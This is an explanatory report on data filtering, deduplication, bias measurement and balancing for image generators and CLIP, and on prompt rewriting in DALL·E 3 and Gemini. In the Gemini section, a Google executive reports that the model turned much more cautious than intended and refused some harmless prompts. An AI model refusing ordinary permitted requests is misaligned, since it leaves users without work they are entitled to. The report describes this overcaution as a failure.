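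Comparing every image with every other to find duplicates would have required hundreds of quadrillions of comparisons, so OpenAI sorted the images into clusters of similar pictures and searched only within each cluster. With 1,024 clusters of equal size, this would cut the work about a thousandfold. In a trial on a small part of the data, the method found 85% of all duplicate pairs and missed those whose two images were in different clusters.

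Clustering a different random sample of the data puts the boundaries in different places, so the team made five clusterings and searched all of them. The search found 97% of the pairs. If each clustering had missed pairs independently, five would have found more than 99.99%, so the clusterings probably tended to separate some of the same pairs.

The search removed almost a quarter of the dataset, several times as much as the filters for sex and violence had removed. The team worried that some of the lost images were useful, since the many versions of the clock might have helped the model learn to draw different times of day. The team trained one model on the full dataset and one on the reduced dataset, and human judges slightly preferred the images from the model trained on the reduced dataset.

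OpenAI then repeated the test with the 50,000 prompts and found no copies. It also found none when it compared each generated image with the entire training set, in case the model had copied a picture other than the one its prompt came from. The true rate of copying for such prompts is therefore very likely below about 1 in 17,000. The test used training captions, the prompts most likely to produce a copy by accident, but did not include deliberate attempts to extract one. Of the three changes to DALL·E 2's data, deduplication has the strongest published evidence, and it also appears to have improved the images.

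### DALL·E 3 and the 2026 models

In its 2022 account, OpenAI named better filters as a next step because they would let it keep more data and might further reduce bias. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes how the company loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for the highest-priority material, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. This enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating women, whose pictures the broad filters had disproportionately removed. Unlike reweighting, this change gave the model more pictures of women to learn from.

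OpenAI did not publish how many images it regained by loosening the filters or how much the bias changed. An early version of DALL·E 3 could still produce nudity and sexual content, and some innocent prompts, such as one about a picnic in a park, occasionally led to suggestive pictures, particularly of women. Without a comparison between models trained with the old and new filters, it is unclear how much the looser filters contributed to these images. OpenAI relied on further safeguards against such images, including filters on inputs and outputs and a system that rewrote users' prompts.

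OpenAI has since published much less about its image data. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) covers refusals and checks on inputs and outputs but has no section on training data. The September card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 has one paragraph on the subject, in which OpenAI says it filters data to reduce personal information and uses safety classifiers to "help prevent or reduce" the use of harmful material, including sexual content involving minors. The paragraph does not give thresholds, the share of data removed or any comparison of filtered and unfiltered models. It is unclear from the two cards whether OpenAI still reweights its data after filtering or now removes sexual images of adults.

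### How much filtering reduces harmful output

Outside researchers have run the kind of test that OpenAI described only in general terms. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator several times on about 8 million images, changing only the share of unsafe ones. LlavaGuard, an open safety classifier, flagged 1.2% of the training images, in categories that included nudity, violence, weapons and self-harm. The team removed the flagged images from one model's training set and repeated them in others to raise the unsafe share. They then tested each model with 9,000 adversarial prompts and 1,000 harmless ones.

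| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe output, adversarial prompts | Unsafe output, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.2% | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| 9.6% | 29.2% | 0.5% |

Removing every flagged image from the original data lowered unsafe output under adversarial prompts by about a fifth. Compared with the model trained on 5% unsafe images, the reduction was about a third. The choice of training data made no measurable difference for harmless prompts. The absolute rates depend on which classifier is used to judge the output, but the model with the cleanest data had the lowest rate under all four classifiers tested.

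The share of unsafe images in the training data affected the output more than their number did. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe output over all prompts when mixed into 8 million images, and to 26.2% when mixed into 1 million. Developers can therefore reduce unsafe output by adding clean data as well as by removing harmful data. Nudity and sexual content in the output depended strongly on the training data, while hateful and self-harm images showed no significant relation to it. This suggests that OpenAI was right to filter sexual images, and that data filters are a poor remedy for images whose harm depends on context.

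Much of the unsafe output remained even after Friedrich and colleagues removed every training image that any of the four classifiers flagged, with 13.6% of outputs still unsafe. Mislabelled training images are too rare to explain this, so the researchers attribute most of the remaining unsafe output to the model combining harmless things it has learned into something harmful. Replacing the component that interprets prompts with one trained to suppress unsafe meanings lowered the rate to 9.6%.

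Further training weakened the benefit of filtering. The team tuned each model on a small set of attractive real photographs, all of which the four classifiers rated safe. The cleanest model's unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, possibly because the tuning made its pictures more realistic. OpenAI had set its filters to catch as many harmful images as possible because it is hard to make a model forget what it has learned, but this result shows that a model can also become less safe without seeing new harmful images. Developers who filter their data need to test again after every later stage of training.

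This experiment is a limited guide to DALL·E 2. Most of the training images were AI-generated, and when the team trained a model on 1.5 million filtered photographs from the web, more of its output was unsafe (23.1%). Evidence from released models is weaker but points the same way. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that people who wanted sexual images found Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developer had filtered its data, unhelpful.

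Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is the hardest test for filtering because a model can combine concepts it learned from separate images. Child safety organisations therefore recommend removing pictures of children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Google and Meta have pledged to follow their recommendations. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev et al., 2025) tested this approach using more than 20 ways of detecting children in image-text pairs. The best method found 94% of the images of children, which would leave millions of them in a dataset of billions.

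They then trained models on filtered data, with a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for the forbidden combination. Filtering made these pictures harder to produce, but a determined user could still get one within 12 prompts with high probability. Even a 20% chance of success per prompt gives a 93% chance of at least one success in 12 attempts (1 − 0.8^12 ≈ 0.93). The children in these pictures looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. Even a perfect filter gave no protection for open-weight models, because someone who can alter the weights can teach the model the missing concept.

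The two studies differ on how much filtering harms a model. Friedrich and colleagues found no loss on standard measures of realism, match to the prompt and human preference. Creţu and colleagues found that their filtered models had trouble drawing a playground, or a young woman when the prompt was "woman" or "mother". Part of the difference comes from what each team removed, since children appear in many more ordinary scenes than unsafe content does. Standard measures also average over thousands of prompts, so a model can lose a subject, or stop drawing women as chief executives, with little change in its score.

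## CLIP: balancing the data behind an image-text encoder

OpenAI's reweighting for DALL·E 2 aimed to restore the balance of the unfiltered data, which already favoured men. Researchers working on CLIP have tried to correct the imbalance in the web data itself, partly because image generators and vision-language models that use CLIP could inherit its biases.

### Measuring the two kinds of bias

Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, defined representation bias and association bias as quantities that anyone can compute from a labelled dataset. Representation bias compares each group's share of the images with a target share π chosen in advance:

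representation bias = the largest value, over all groups, of |π − the group's actual share|

Association bias compares how common a label, such as an occupation, is inside and outside a group:

association bias = the largest value, over all groups and labels, of |P(label | in the group) − P(label | not in the group)|

As an example, take 1,000 pictures that each show one person:

| | Men | Women | Share of the men | Share of the women |
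|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 120 | 20 | 20% | 5% |
| Nurse | 12 | 60 | 2% | 15% |
| Other | 468 | 320 | 78% | 80% |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 100% | 100% |

If the target is half men and half women, the representation bias is 0.10, because men make up 60% of the pictures. The association bias is 0.15, the gap between the shares of men and women who are engineers. Deleting 200 pictures of men at random would bring the representation bias to zero but leave the association bias unchanged, since a fifth of the remaining men would still be engineers. To remove both biases, a developer could also delete 60 male engineers, 52 female nurses and 8 other women. Men and women would then each have 20 engineers, 8 nurses and 312 others, but the developer would have deleted almost a third of the dataset.

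Similar measures work for a trained model. To test CLIP for representation bias, researchers give it pictures that are mostly unrelated to gender, such as cars or animals, and compare the average probabilities it assigns to the labels "man" and "woman". To test for association bias, they compare the probabilities it assigns to the label "nurse" for photographs of men and photographs of women.

### How much of the bias the data explain

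Until recently, nobody had labelled the people in a web-scale dataset, so researchers could only assume that a model's bias matched its data. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, by Girrbach and colleagues, measured the link. The team trained classifiers to label the perceived gender and race or ethnicity of almost 200 million detected people, of whom about 42% were men and 35% women. Among images whose captions contained crime-related words, men were overrepresented by 57% relative to their share of the dataset, Black people by 51% and Middle Eastern people by 206%.

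The team then took 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they calculated the share of women in the matching images and measured how much closer CLIP placed the word to pictures of women than to pictures of men. In a straight-line fit, the share of women explained 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's placement of the words, depending on which photographs the team used to test the model. For two early versions of Stable Diffusion, it explained 63% and 64%.

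These percentages measure how well the data predict each word's lean towards women or men relative to other words. They would not change if a model shifted every word towards men by the same amount, so they do not mean that balanced data would remove 60% to 70% of the bias. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not white.

### Routine cleaning can widen the gaps

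Developers often change the make-up of a dataset while trying to improve something else. For example, one training set published with DataComp keeps only the 30% of CommonPool's pairs with the highest CLIP similarity. *Who's in and who's out?* applied the same filter to a version of CommonPool with 12.8 million pairs and compared the pass rates of different groups, or the share of each group's pairs that the filter kept.

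Captions containing words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" had lower pass rates than captions with other identity words. English captions passed 48% of the time, more often than those in any other common language. This gap was to be expected because CLIP was trained on English captions, but pages from non-Western countries sometimes had lower pass rates even when the auditors looked only at English text.

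For images, the auditors ran Amazon's face analysis software on 100,000 pictures and studied the 11,000 or so that contained exactly one face. The software labelled 42.1% more of these pictures male than female before filtering, and 63.9% more after. The auditors call this exclusion amplification, meaning that a group already scarce in the raw data loses a larger share of its examples than a common group does. Below the age of 20, however, girls outnumbered boys in the raw data and passed the filter at a higher rate.

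Race fit the pattern less well. When the auditors grouped faces using CLIP's vectors, the Asian group had the lowest pass rate, the white majority the second lowest, and the Black group the highest. The filter was also more likely to pass captions containing "technology" or "career" if they mentioned a man, and captions containing "queen" if they mentioned a woman.

Pass rates cannot show that CLIP reacted to gender itself, because websites with many pictures of women might have worse alt-text. The filtered dataset has the larger imbalance whatever the cause. Software also guessed the auditors' group labels, so small differences between groups are unreliable.

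Removing duplicates can have a similar effect. OpenAI removed near-copies from DALL·E 2's data. A later method, SemDeDup, also removes images that show much the same thing, which can halve the compute needed for training. It converts each image into a CLIP vector and groups the vectors into clusters. Within each cluster, it treats images with very similar vectors as duplicates and keeps only the one farthest from the cluster's centre.

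In *FairDeDup*, Slyman, Lee and colleagues made use of the finding that accuracy hardly depends on which duplicate is kept. They wrote captions for 110 combinations of age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity, and averaged the CLIP vectors of each combination's captions into a prototype. As their algorithm works through a cluster, it tracks the average similarity between the images kept so far and each prototype. At the next set of duplicates, it finds the prototype with the lowest average and keeps the image most similar to that prototype. If the images kept from a cluster of medical staff mostly show young men, the algorithm would keep a picture of an older woman over one of another young man. It tracks each cluster separately, so extra images of female nurses cannot make up for missing images of female doctors.

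The team trained three CLIP models of the same design: one on all the LAION-400M pairs still online, one on a half chosen by SemDeDup, and one on a half chosen by FairDeDup. They tested each model on FACET, a set of photographs of people in 52 classes, mostly occupations, with labels for perceived gender, age and skin tone. The table gives the difference in recall between two groups, in percentage points. A gender gap of 10 would mean, for example, that the model correctly labelled 80% of the male guitarists and 70% of the female ones, or the reverse.

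| Gap in recall on FACET | Full data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, average over classes | 10.4 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
| Gender, worst class | 30.3 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
| Skin tone, average | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| Skin tone, worst class | 35.4 | 34.2 | 32.0 |
| Middle-aged and young, average | 6.3 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| Middle-aged and old, average | 9.8 | 9.6 | 8.7 |

Ordinary deduplication widened the gender gaps, and FairDeDup reversed the increase for the worst class but only about half of it on average. FairDeDup was as accurate as ordinary deduplication on the ImageNet test. With either method, the correct label was among the model's top five guesses 89.7% of the time, compared with 89.9% for the model trained on the full data.

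Most of the differences in averages are under one point and come from a single model per dataset, so they may partly be due to chance. Slyman and colleagues therefore also checked the selection directly, by deduplicating FACET's labelled images ten times. The share of people not labelled masculine fell from 32.9% to 31.9% with SemDeDup and to 32.3% with FairDeDup, a small but consistent difference. FairDeDup's rule chooses only among images in the same cluster, so it has little effect when the clustering has already separated male and female dancers.

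### Balancing the data before training

FairDeDup limits the damage from a step that developers take for other reasons. In 2024 Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, tested how much a developer could gain by balancing the data on purpose. Their algorithm, Multi-Modal Moment Matching (M4), gives each example a weight q. Let s be 1 if an example shows a woman and 0 if it shows a man, and let y be 1 if it has a certain label, such as "engineer". M4 looks for weights that keep two averages close to zero:

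average of q(s − π) ≈ 0

average of q(s − π)y ≈ 0, for every label

In the table of 1,000 pictures, with π at 0.5, each female engineer adds 0.5 to the sum used to compute the second average, and each male engineer subtracts 0.5. With every weight at 1, the engineers' contributions total −50. Giving each male engineer a weight of 1/6 brings the total to zero. When both conditions hold exactly, women make up the target share of the whole dataset and of every occupation, so gender and occupation are independent.

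M4 processes one example at a time, which makes it practical for billions of pairs, and it keeps the weights as even as the conditions allow. The team kept each example with a probability equal to its weight. This removed only about 10% of the data, far less than in the example above, presumably because most web pictures don't show anyone in a listed occupation.

The researchers trained more than 150 models, typically on 1 billion image-text pairs each from WebLI, Google's private dataset. Some models trained only on the original data and some only on balanced data. A third group switched from one to the other partway through training, to show how quickly CLIP learns and unlearns a bias.

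Balancing the data reduced both biases, but representation bias was much easier to fix. It depended heavily on the data used last in training, even if that was only the final 10%, so a developer can reduce it by fine-tuning an existing model on balanced data. Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent training on balanced data, whether that came first or last. This is probably because representation bias is a single overall skew towards one gender, while association bias is spread across many links between words and pictures.

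Associations can also return indirectly. Even if the data contain equal numbers of male and female pilots, a cockpit looks like machinery, and other pictures may link machinery to men. The team tried to prevent this by also removing correlations between gender and related items, such as "computer" and "briefcase", which a language model had suggested. This reduced representation bias further, but association bias was worse than with balancing alone, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many conditions at once.

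Balancing improved image classification but made the models worse at matching pictures with their captions. Both effects occurred because M4 removed mainly pictures of people. ImageNet contains few people, so a model trained on proportionally more pictures of objects does better on it, but people appear in more than 40% of the pictures in COCO, a common test of caption matching.

Balancing no longer hurt performance in a test of SigLIP, a later encoder of the same type, when the team also filtered out poorly matched pairs. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.0% without balancing to 77.5% with it, and the correct COCO caption was among the top five 87.1% of the time, up from 86.0%. To measure association bias, the team showed the model one man and one woman and asked which of them had a given occupation. For the worst occupation, the gap between choosing the man and choosing the woman fell from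 38.8 to 29.9 points on one set of faces, from 38.2 to 33.7 on another, and from 28.4 to 20.5 on more varied photographs. Roughly three-quarters or more of the gap remained in each case. The CommonPool audit also found that this kind of filter for poorly matched pairs excludes some groups more than others.

Google DeepMind has since used the method in a released product. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original SigLIP matched random pictures with "men" rather than "women" more than 85% of the time, a representation bias of 35.5 points from an even split. For SigLIP 2 at the same size, the bias was 7.3 points. The team also changed the training objective and the mix of languages, so balancing may not explain the whole drop. Their fairness tests found little or no narrowing of the accuracy gaps between richer and poorer households or between world regions,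 and did not cover association bias.

Collecting more data does not have the same effect. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, trained encoders on 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion pairs without balancing them. The models matched random pictures with "male" 83% to 88% of the time, with no consistent change as the data grew, and association bias did not fall either. Birhane and colleagues had earlier found that a CLIP model trained on the larger of two LAION datasets labelled far more Black men "criminal" than one trained on the smaller. The two studies used different measures, but Wang and colleagues drew their smaller datasets at random from the largest, so all three had the same composition. Their result suggests that composition matters more for these biases than size.

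### Correcting an encoder after training

Few organisations can afford to retrain an encoder on balanced data, so much recent work tries to correct finished ones. Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, change the vectors that CLIP produces. To correct the vector for "a photo of a doctor", they compute the vectors for "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". Subtracting one from the other cancels most of what they share and leaves a direction that represents gender. The method splits the original vector into a part along this direction and a part at right angles to it, then shrinks the first part. Some earlier methods removed everything that the two prompts had in common with the original vector, including much of the meaning of "doctor".

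The team tested the method on three uses of CLIP. All figures are percentages or points, and lower is better for the bias measures.

| Use and measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising people in FACET: average gender gap | 8.9 | 8.3 |
| Recognising people in FACET: largest gender gap | 49.8 | 47.5 |
| Searching for photographs: gender skew of the results | 20.3 | 11.8 |
| Searching for photographs: right image in the top five | 91.0 | 90.4 |
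| Generating images of 34 occupations: gender imbalance | 47.9 | 39.7 |
| Generating images: right gender when the prompt gives one | 75.4 | 74.6 |

The correction nearly halved the skew in search results but barely changed the gaps in recognition. In image generation, correcting the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 lowered the imbalance score from 47.9 to 39.7, which corresponds to a change in the gender split for a typical occupation from 84:16 to about 78:22. The method's main advantage over its rivals is that it does less damage to the model. One older technique reduced the imbalance equally well, but when a prompt specified a gender, its images showed that gender only 53% of the time.

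Other recent results are also uneven. *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (2026) corrects the model while it is in use. One of its six scores for age bias fell from 0.421 to 0.151, but the other five fell by less than 0.04 each. *IndicFairFace* (2026) addresses bias between Indian states and reports that one corrected encoder lost an average of only 0.13% accuracy over 35 classification tests. Many of those tests involve cars, aircraft and other objects, so they show that the correction did little harm on unrelated tasks but don't measure whether it made other systems fairer. In medicine, *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) found only weak evidence that fine-tuning CLIP on medical data improved a score combining accuracy and fairness. The results varied widely between runs, and BLIP-2, which uses the same visual encoder, became less fair on most measures.

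All of these corrections assume that a fairer encoder leads to fairer systems. Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption for vision-language models in *From Global to Local*. They connected ten CLIP models with similar accuracy but different levels of bias to the same language model, as in LLaVA. They then compared each encoder's bias with the bias of the finished system when it answered questions about pictures or wrote captions. None of the 28 correlations was statistically significant. The strongest was 0.61, and most were weak.

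Ramos and colleagues attribute this to the connecting layer, which learns to convert each encoder's output into the form the fixed language model expects. The average similarity between the ten systems' representations of pictures rose from 0.940 before that training to 0.994 after it. The explanation is plausible, but ten models are too few to confirm it, since only a correlation above about 0.65 would have been statistically significant. The team also compared encoders whose levels of bias differed naturally, and did not test any that had been deliberately corrected.

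The gains therefore seem to depend on how a system uses the encoder. Search tools rank pictures directly by CLIP's vectors, so correcting the vectors changes the results. A chatbot that accepts images adds further training and a language model between the encoder and the answer, so developers have little reason to expect a fairer encoder alone to make the answers fair. A low overall bias score for the encoder may also hide a strong bias on particular subjects. In this study, the model with the fourth-lowest overall gender bias was the most biased of the 29 tested on pictures of people with guitars.

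### Who chooses the target, and who assigns the labels

Critics can object that balancing needs a target and that no target is neutral. The gender ratio in a dataset of nurses could match the current workforce, the population or an even split, and each choice reflects a different idea of fairness. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues leave π for the user to set because the right value depends on the context. They defend an even split when a picture contains no evidence about gender, because a model then has no reason to favour "man" over "woman". This argument justifies correcting a model that matches cars with men, but it does not determine what share of the nurses in a dataset should be men.

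Developers who leave the data alone are still choosing a target, because they accept the proportions of the web. *Who's in and who's out?* similarly argues that any rule for discarding data involves a judgement about which data are good. Developers who use an algorithm such as M4 must at least write down their target, so others can dispute it.

The labels are harder to defend because software cannot see how people identify, and most of these studies recognise only two genders. In Girrbach and colleagues' work, the gender classifier never confused men with women when checked against human labels, although it sometimes relied on clothing when the person was mostly hidden. The race labels were much less certain. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.64 between the classifier and people, and 0.65 between two people. A better classifier would not solve this,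 because race categories are partly a matter of opinion. Labels for millions of people could also help someone build tools for surveillance or profiling, so the team releases them only on request and under terms of use.

Their main defence is that they use the labels for statistics about a whole dataset. For that purpose, the relevant fact is how people appear to others, because stereotypes are applied by appearance. Another answer is to avoid labels, as FairDeDup does. It needs only written descriptions of the groups, but it relies on CLIP's biased representation of what those groups look like. Lian and colleagues compared methods with and without demographic labels and found no consistent advantage for those with labels, partly because methods trained on close-ups of faces worked poorly on full-body photographs.

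But even a method that works without labels needs them for testing. Lian and colleagues used another model to guess the gender of the people in their generated pictures, and human annotators checked the most skewed occupations. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues suggest using Casual Conversations, a dataset whose participants described themselves. Researchers can ask the people in a test set to do this, but not the people in 400 million pictures from the web.

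## DALL·E 3 and Gemini: rewriting prompts to diversify people

A developer needs access to the training data to balance it, or to the weights to correct an encoder. It takes less work to leave both unchanged and rewrite the prompt before it reaches the image generator, as OpenAI did for DALL·E 3 in 2023. In February 2024, Google launched an image tool in its Gemini chatbot that also aimed to show a range of people. Within three weeks, Google had to stop the tool from generating images of people.

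### How the rewriting works

When a user asked ChatGPT for a picture, GPT-4 wrote a longer prompt and sent that to DALL·E 3. The extra detail improves pictures of any subject. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, found that GPT-4 expanded "generate a banana" into a description of a ripe, unpeeled banana on a white background.

Rewriting prompts can also reduce bias. When a prompt includes people without specifying their gender or ethnicity, the language model adds a description of them, and the image generator draws from the new prompt. A prompt for "a veterinarian" might produce a Black woman in one picture and an elderly Korean man in the next.

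This method needs no retraining and no labels on the training pictures. But the generator keeps whatever bias it learned from its data, and that bias reappears whenever the language model fails to add a description. The effect of the added words also varies by generator. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), a pilot study of five occupations, found that wording meant to increase diversity made pictures from Google's Imagen 4 much more varied but changed those from DALL·E 3 little. It also found that Grok-2 Image often overcorrected, so that its pictures became uniform again.

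### What OpenAI measured

In early tests of DALL·E 3, the people in users' pictures were mostly white, young and female. In response, OpenAI tuned the system instructions that tell ChatGPT how to write prompts, so that it would describe more diverse people. OpenAI also tried having another language model revise ChatGPT's prompt. The table gives the scores for each combination.

| System instructions | No second rewrite | Second rewrite by GPT-4 | Second rewrite by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
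|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned | 64.0 (released) | 75.3 | 77.1 |

Each score combines accuracy on several tasks that represent the behaviour OpenAI wanted, and OpenAI warns that the scores are meaningful only relative to each other. The second rewrite helped far more than the tuned instructions. Even with untuned instructions, the second rewrite scored higher than the version OpenAI released, which achieved only about a fifth of the best combination's improvement. OpenAI says it chose that version to balance latency, performance and user experience. A second rewrite makes the user wait longer because another language model has to run before every picture.

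OpenAI says its tests of demographic bias checked how ChatGPT modified the prompts, so the table doesn't show how much more varied the pictures became. Baum and Villasenor examined both the rewritten prompts and the pictures in March and April 2024. For "a group of rich people", DALL·E 3's rewritten prompt included "a diverse group", and slightly fewer than half of 20 pictures showed some variety of skin tone. For "rich people", without "a group of", the rewritten prompt did not mention diversity. For "a successful person", none of the 20 rewritten prompts specified an ethnicity, gender or age, and all 20 pictures showed a young white man. These samples are small, but they suggest that the correction depended on incidental wording and missed a prompt that badly needed it.

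### Over-specified prompts

The language model can also add descriptions where they don't belong. In an example from OpenAI, it rewrote a prompt for a scene with tiny potato kings on thrones to include a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman among the potato citizens.

Even a suitable description of a person can change other parts of the image. When OpenAI added the word "Japanese" to a prompt about an elderly man reading in a park, the park in the image also changed. In a prompt about two musicians, calling the guitarist Asian made the violinist look Asian as well, although the prompt didn't specify her ethnicity. Calling the guitarist African did not affect the violinist in this way. OpenAI acknowledges that automatic rewriting may alter a prompt's meaning, introduce its own biases and conflict with what the user wants.

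### What happened with Gemini

On 21 February 2024, social media users began sharing Gemini pictures that showed the US Founding Fathers as people of colour (Morris, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, 2024). Others received a female pope, or gay couples when they had asked for straight ones (Axios, *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies*, 2024). Baum and Villasenor mention racially diverse German soldiers of the Second World War. Some users reported that they could not get Gemini to draw a white man. Elon Musk and other critics, many of them on the political right, accused Google of racism against white people.

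Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people on 22 February. The next day, in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) wrote that two things had gone wrong. Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people but had not allowed for prompts that clearly should not produce a range. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive. Raghavan added that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get one.

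Raghavan did not explain how the tuning worked, and the common account that Gemini secretly rewrote prompts comes from people outside Google. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, quoted by Fast Company Middle East, feared that companies were changing prompts "under the hood" as a quick, cheap fix. Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until the company fired her, wrote in Time that Gemini probably had a submodule designed to show darker skin tones. According to an essay published by the Australian Academy of the Humanities, nobody outside Google knows for certain whether Gemini rewrote prompts.

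Google's later tests support part of this inference. Gemini generated images with Imagen 2, and Google reports in *Imagen 3* (2024) that 71% of Imagen 2's pictures of people in 140 professions showed the three lightest of ten skin tones. A model with that default is unlikely to have drawn Black Founding Fathers without being asked to, so Google had probably added something for Gemini, perhaps prompt rewriting or further training of the image model.

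### Why one rule fails on both prompts

A developer could have the language model pick one of two genders and one of four ethnicities at random whenever a prompt mentions a person without giving a gender or ethnicity.

For "a doctor", the rule produces a white man one time in eight. Real doctors include people of every combination of race and gender, so none of the pictures is wrong. A user who asks for four pictures has a 1 in 4,096 chance of getting four white men.

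The rule also applies to the prompt "A signer of the US Declaration of Independence", because it mentions a person without stating a gender or ethnicity. But all 56 signers were white men, so on average seven out of eight pictures will be inaccurate, and the chance that four pictures are all accurate is one in 4,096. The rule should check whether the prompt already implies these details, not just whether the user has stated them.

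Some historical settings limit the variety of people an image should show without eliminating it. Nearly all surgeons in the American Civil War were white men, but a few women and Black men also served, so showing either a random mix of people or only white men would misrepresent them.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured this error in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. They compiled 600 examples of participants in historical events and used Wikipedia to establish which of seven racial groups the participants in each example belonged to. They asked DALL·E 3 to draw the participants, with and without a request for diversity, and ran a face classifier on the pictures. Accuracy is the share of the seven racial groups that a picture correctly includes or leaves out.

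| Prompt to DALL·E 3 | Accuracy | Surplus racial groups per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| With a request for diversity (two wordings) | 56.4% to 56.6% | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| With the same request and facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% to 69.5% | 1.0 to 1.1 |

For the last row, a language model looked up who had taken part in the event before the image generator drew anything. This more than reversed the loss of historical accuracy, which suggests that a system can rewrite prompts for variety and keep the images accurate if it checks the facts first. Some of the surplus groups may be errors by the face classifier, because a single misjudged face can count as an extra group. The test covered only historical events, so it does not show whether looking up facts would make pictures of "a doctor" less varied.

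OpenAI tested later generators for the same fault, using prompts such as "the founding fathers" that should always give the same result. DALL·E 3 showed the expected people 92% of the time, and its 2025 successor, 4o image generation, did so 97% of the time. The successor also gave more varied results on open-ended prompts, so a generator can become more varied without becoming less historically accurate.

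### How the feature returned

In late August 2024, six months after the pause, Google announced that Gemini would generate images of people again, together with the new model Imagen 3. TechCentral.ie's *Google updates AI image generation tools after ‘inaccuracy’ incident* (2024) reported that only paying subscribers would have access, and Google started with prompts in English. In October everyone could use Imagen 3 in Gemini, but free users still could not generate people, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Powerful AI Image Generator is Now Available on Gemini* (2024). 9to5Google's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* reports that they began to get access later.

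Google's *New in Gemini* credits technical improvements, better evaluation sets, red-teaming and clear product principles, but does not explain how the updated Gemini handled prompts that don't describe the people to be drawn. Gemini still would not draw minors or photorealistic, identifiable individuals.

Google published more about the model itself. Its red-teamers looked for historical inaccuracies, and a separate team checked how the model depicted groups whose membership is defined by history or culture. That team found that the model behaved as users would expect, but Google gives no error rate. In pictures of the 140 professions, the share with the three lightest skin tones fell from 71% with Imagen 2 to 59% with Imagen 3, and the share of women rose from 30% to 36%. The two darkest of the ten tones still appeared in only 0.3% of pictures.

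### The dispute over the right default

Google, OpenAI and Adobe all hold that a user's description of people should override the default. They differ on how to draw people when the prompt doesn't describe them.

Developers can try to match a population, but they have to choose which one. In an announcement quoted by Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images*, OpenAI said an earlier technique made DALL·E reflect the diversity of the world's population. Jack Krawczyk, who led the Gemini product, said Google designed its image tool to reflect a different group, its global user base. For pictures of jobs, developers could match the actual workforce. Women make up 16% of engineers and 87% of nurses in US data, so a generator that did this would still draw mostly male engineers and female nurses. That is right if the picture is meant to describe the world as it is,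 but harder to defend if pictures also influence who people imagine in a job. Google says it wants Imagen 3's output to reflect that anyone can be a doctor or a nurse.

Another option is to match the people shown to the context. Maginative reports that Adobe uses the location in a user's profile to show ethnicities common in that region. OpenAI said in 2025 that it eventually wanted defaults closer to each user's location. Baum and Villasenor argue that images should be realistic about the place they depict, so street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo should show different people. If a user in Tokyo asks for a street in Reykjavik, the two locations conflict, and the place in the prompt is surely the better guide. The user's location is more useful for a prompt that names no place, such as "a doctor", although relying on it can hide local minorities.

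A developer could also find out what the user wants. Mitchell argues that Gemini should have determined whether a user was seeking historical or diverse images, and whether the request was ambiguous. A chatbot could ask the user to clarify an ambiguous request. Google instead invites users to request changes after they see the first picture, and OpenAI points to personalisation settings. Asking respects the user's purpose, but a question before every picture of a person would be tiresome. Software that requests pictures automatically may also have nobody to answer, so developers still need a default for when no one replies.

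OpenAI says there is no single correct balance, and acknowledged in 2023 that DALL·E 3's default might not match the demographic make-up of any culture or region. A single picture may show only one person, so it can't match a population. A default can be fair only across many pictures, and developers have to test it across many pictures too.

### Skew in recent generators

The average shares of men and women can hide association bias, since a generator that draws only male engineers and only female nurses may still draw men half the time. Google therefore also measures the share of prompts for which every picture shows the same perceived gender, which fell from 50% with Imagen 2 to 15% with Imagen 3. OpenAI found that 46% of its prompts for individuals produced more than one gender in 20 attempts with 4o image generation, up from 35% with DALL·E 3.

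The table brings together averages from three audits.

| Generator | Prompts | Men | White people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | Individuals, such as "a doctor" | 86% | 90% |
| 4o image generation | The same | 79% | 67% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | Four phrases such as "a person" | 71% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | The same | 6% | 96% |
| Four versions of Stable Diffusion | 20 occupations | 76% | 59% |

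The top two rows are OpenAI's figures from March 2025. DALL·E 3's male majority is consistent with the female majority in its early tests, because the early pictures were made from the test users' own requests.

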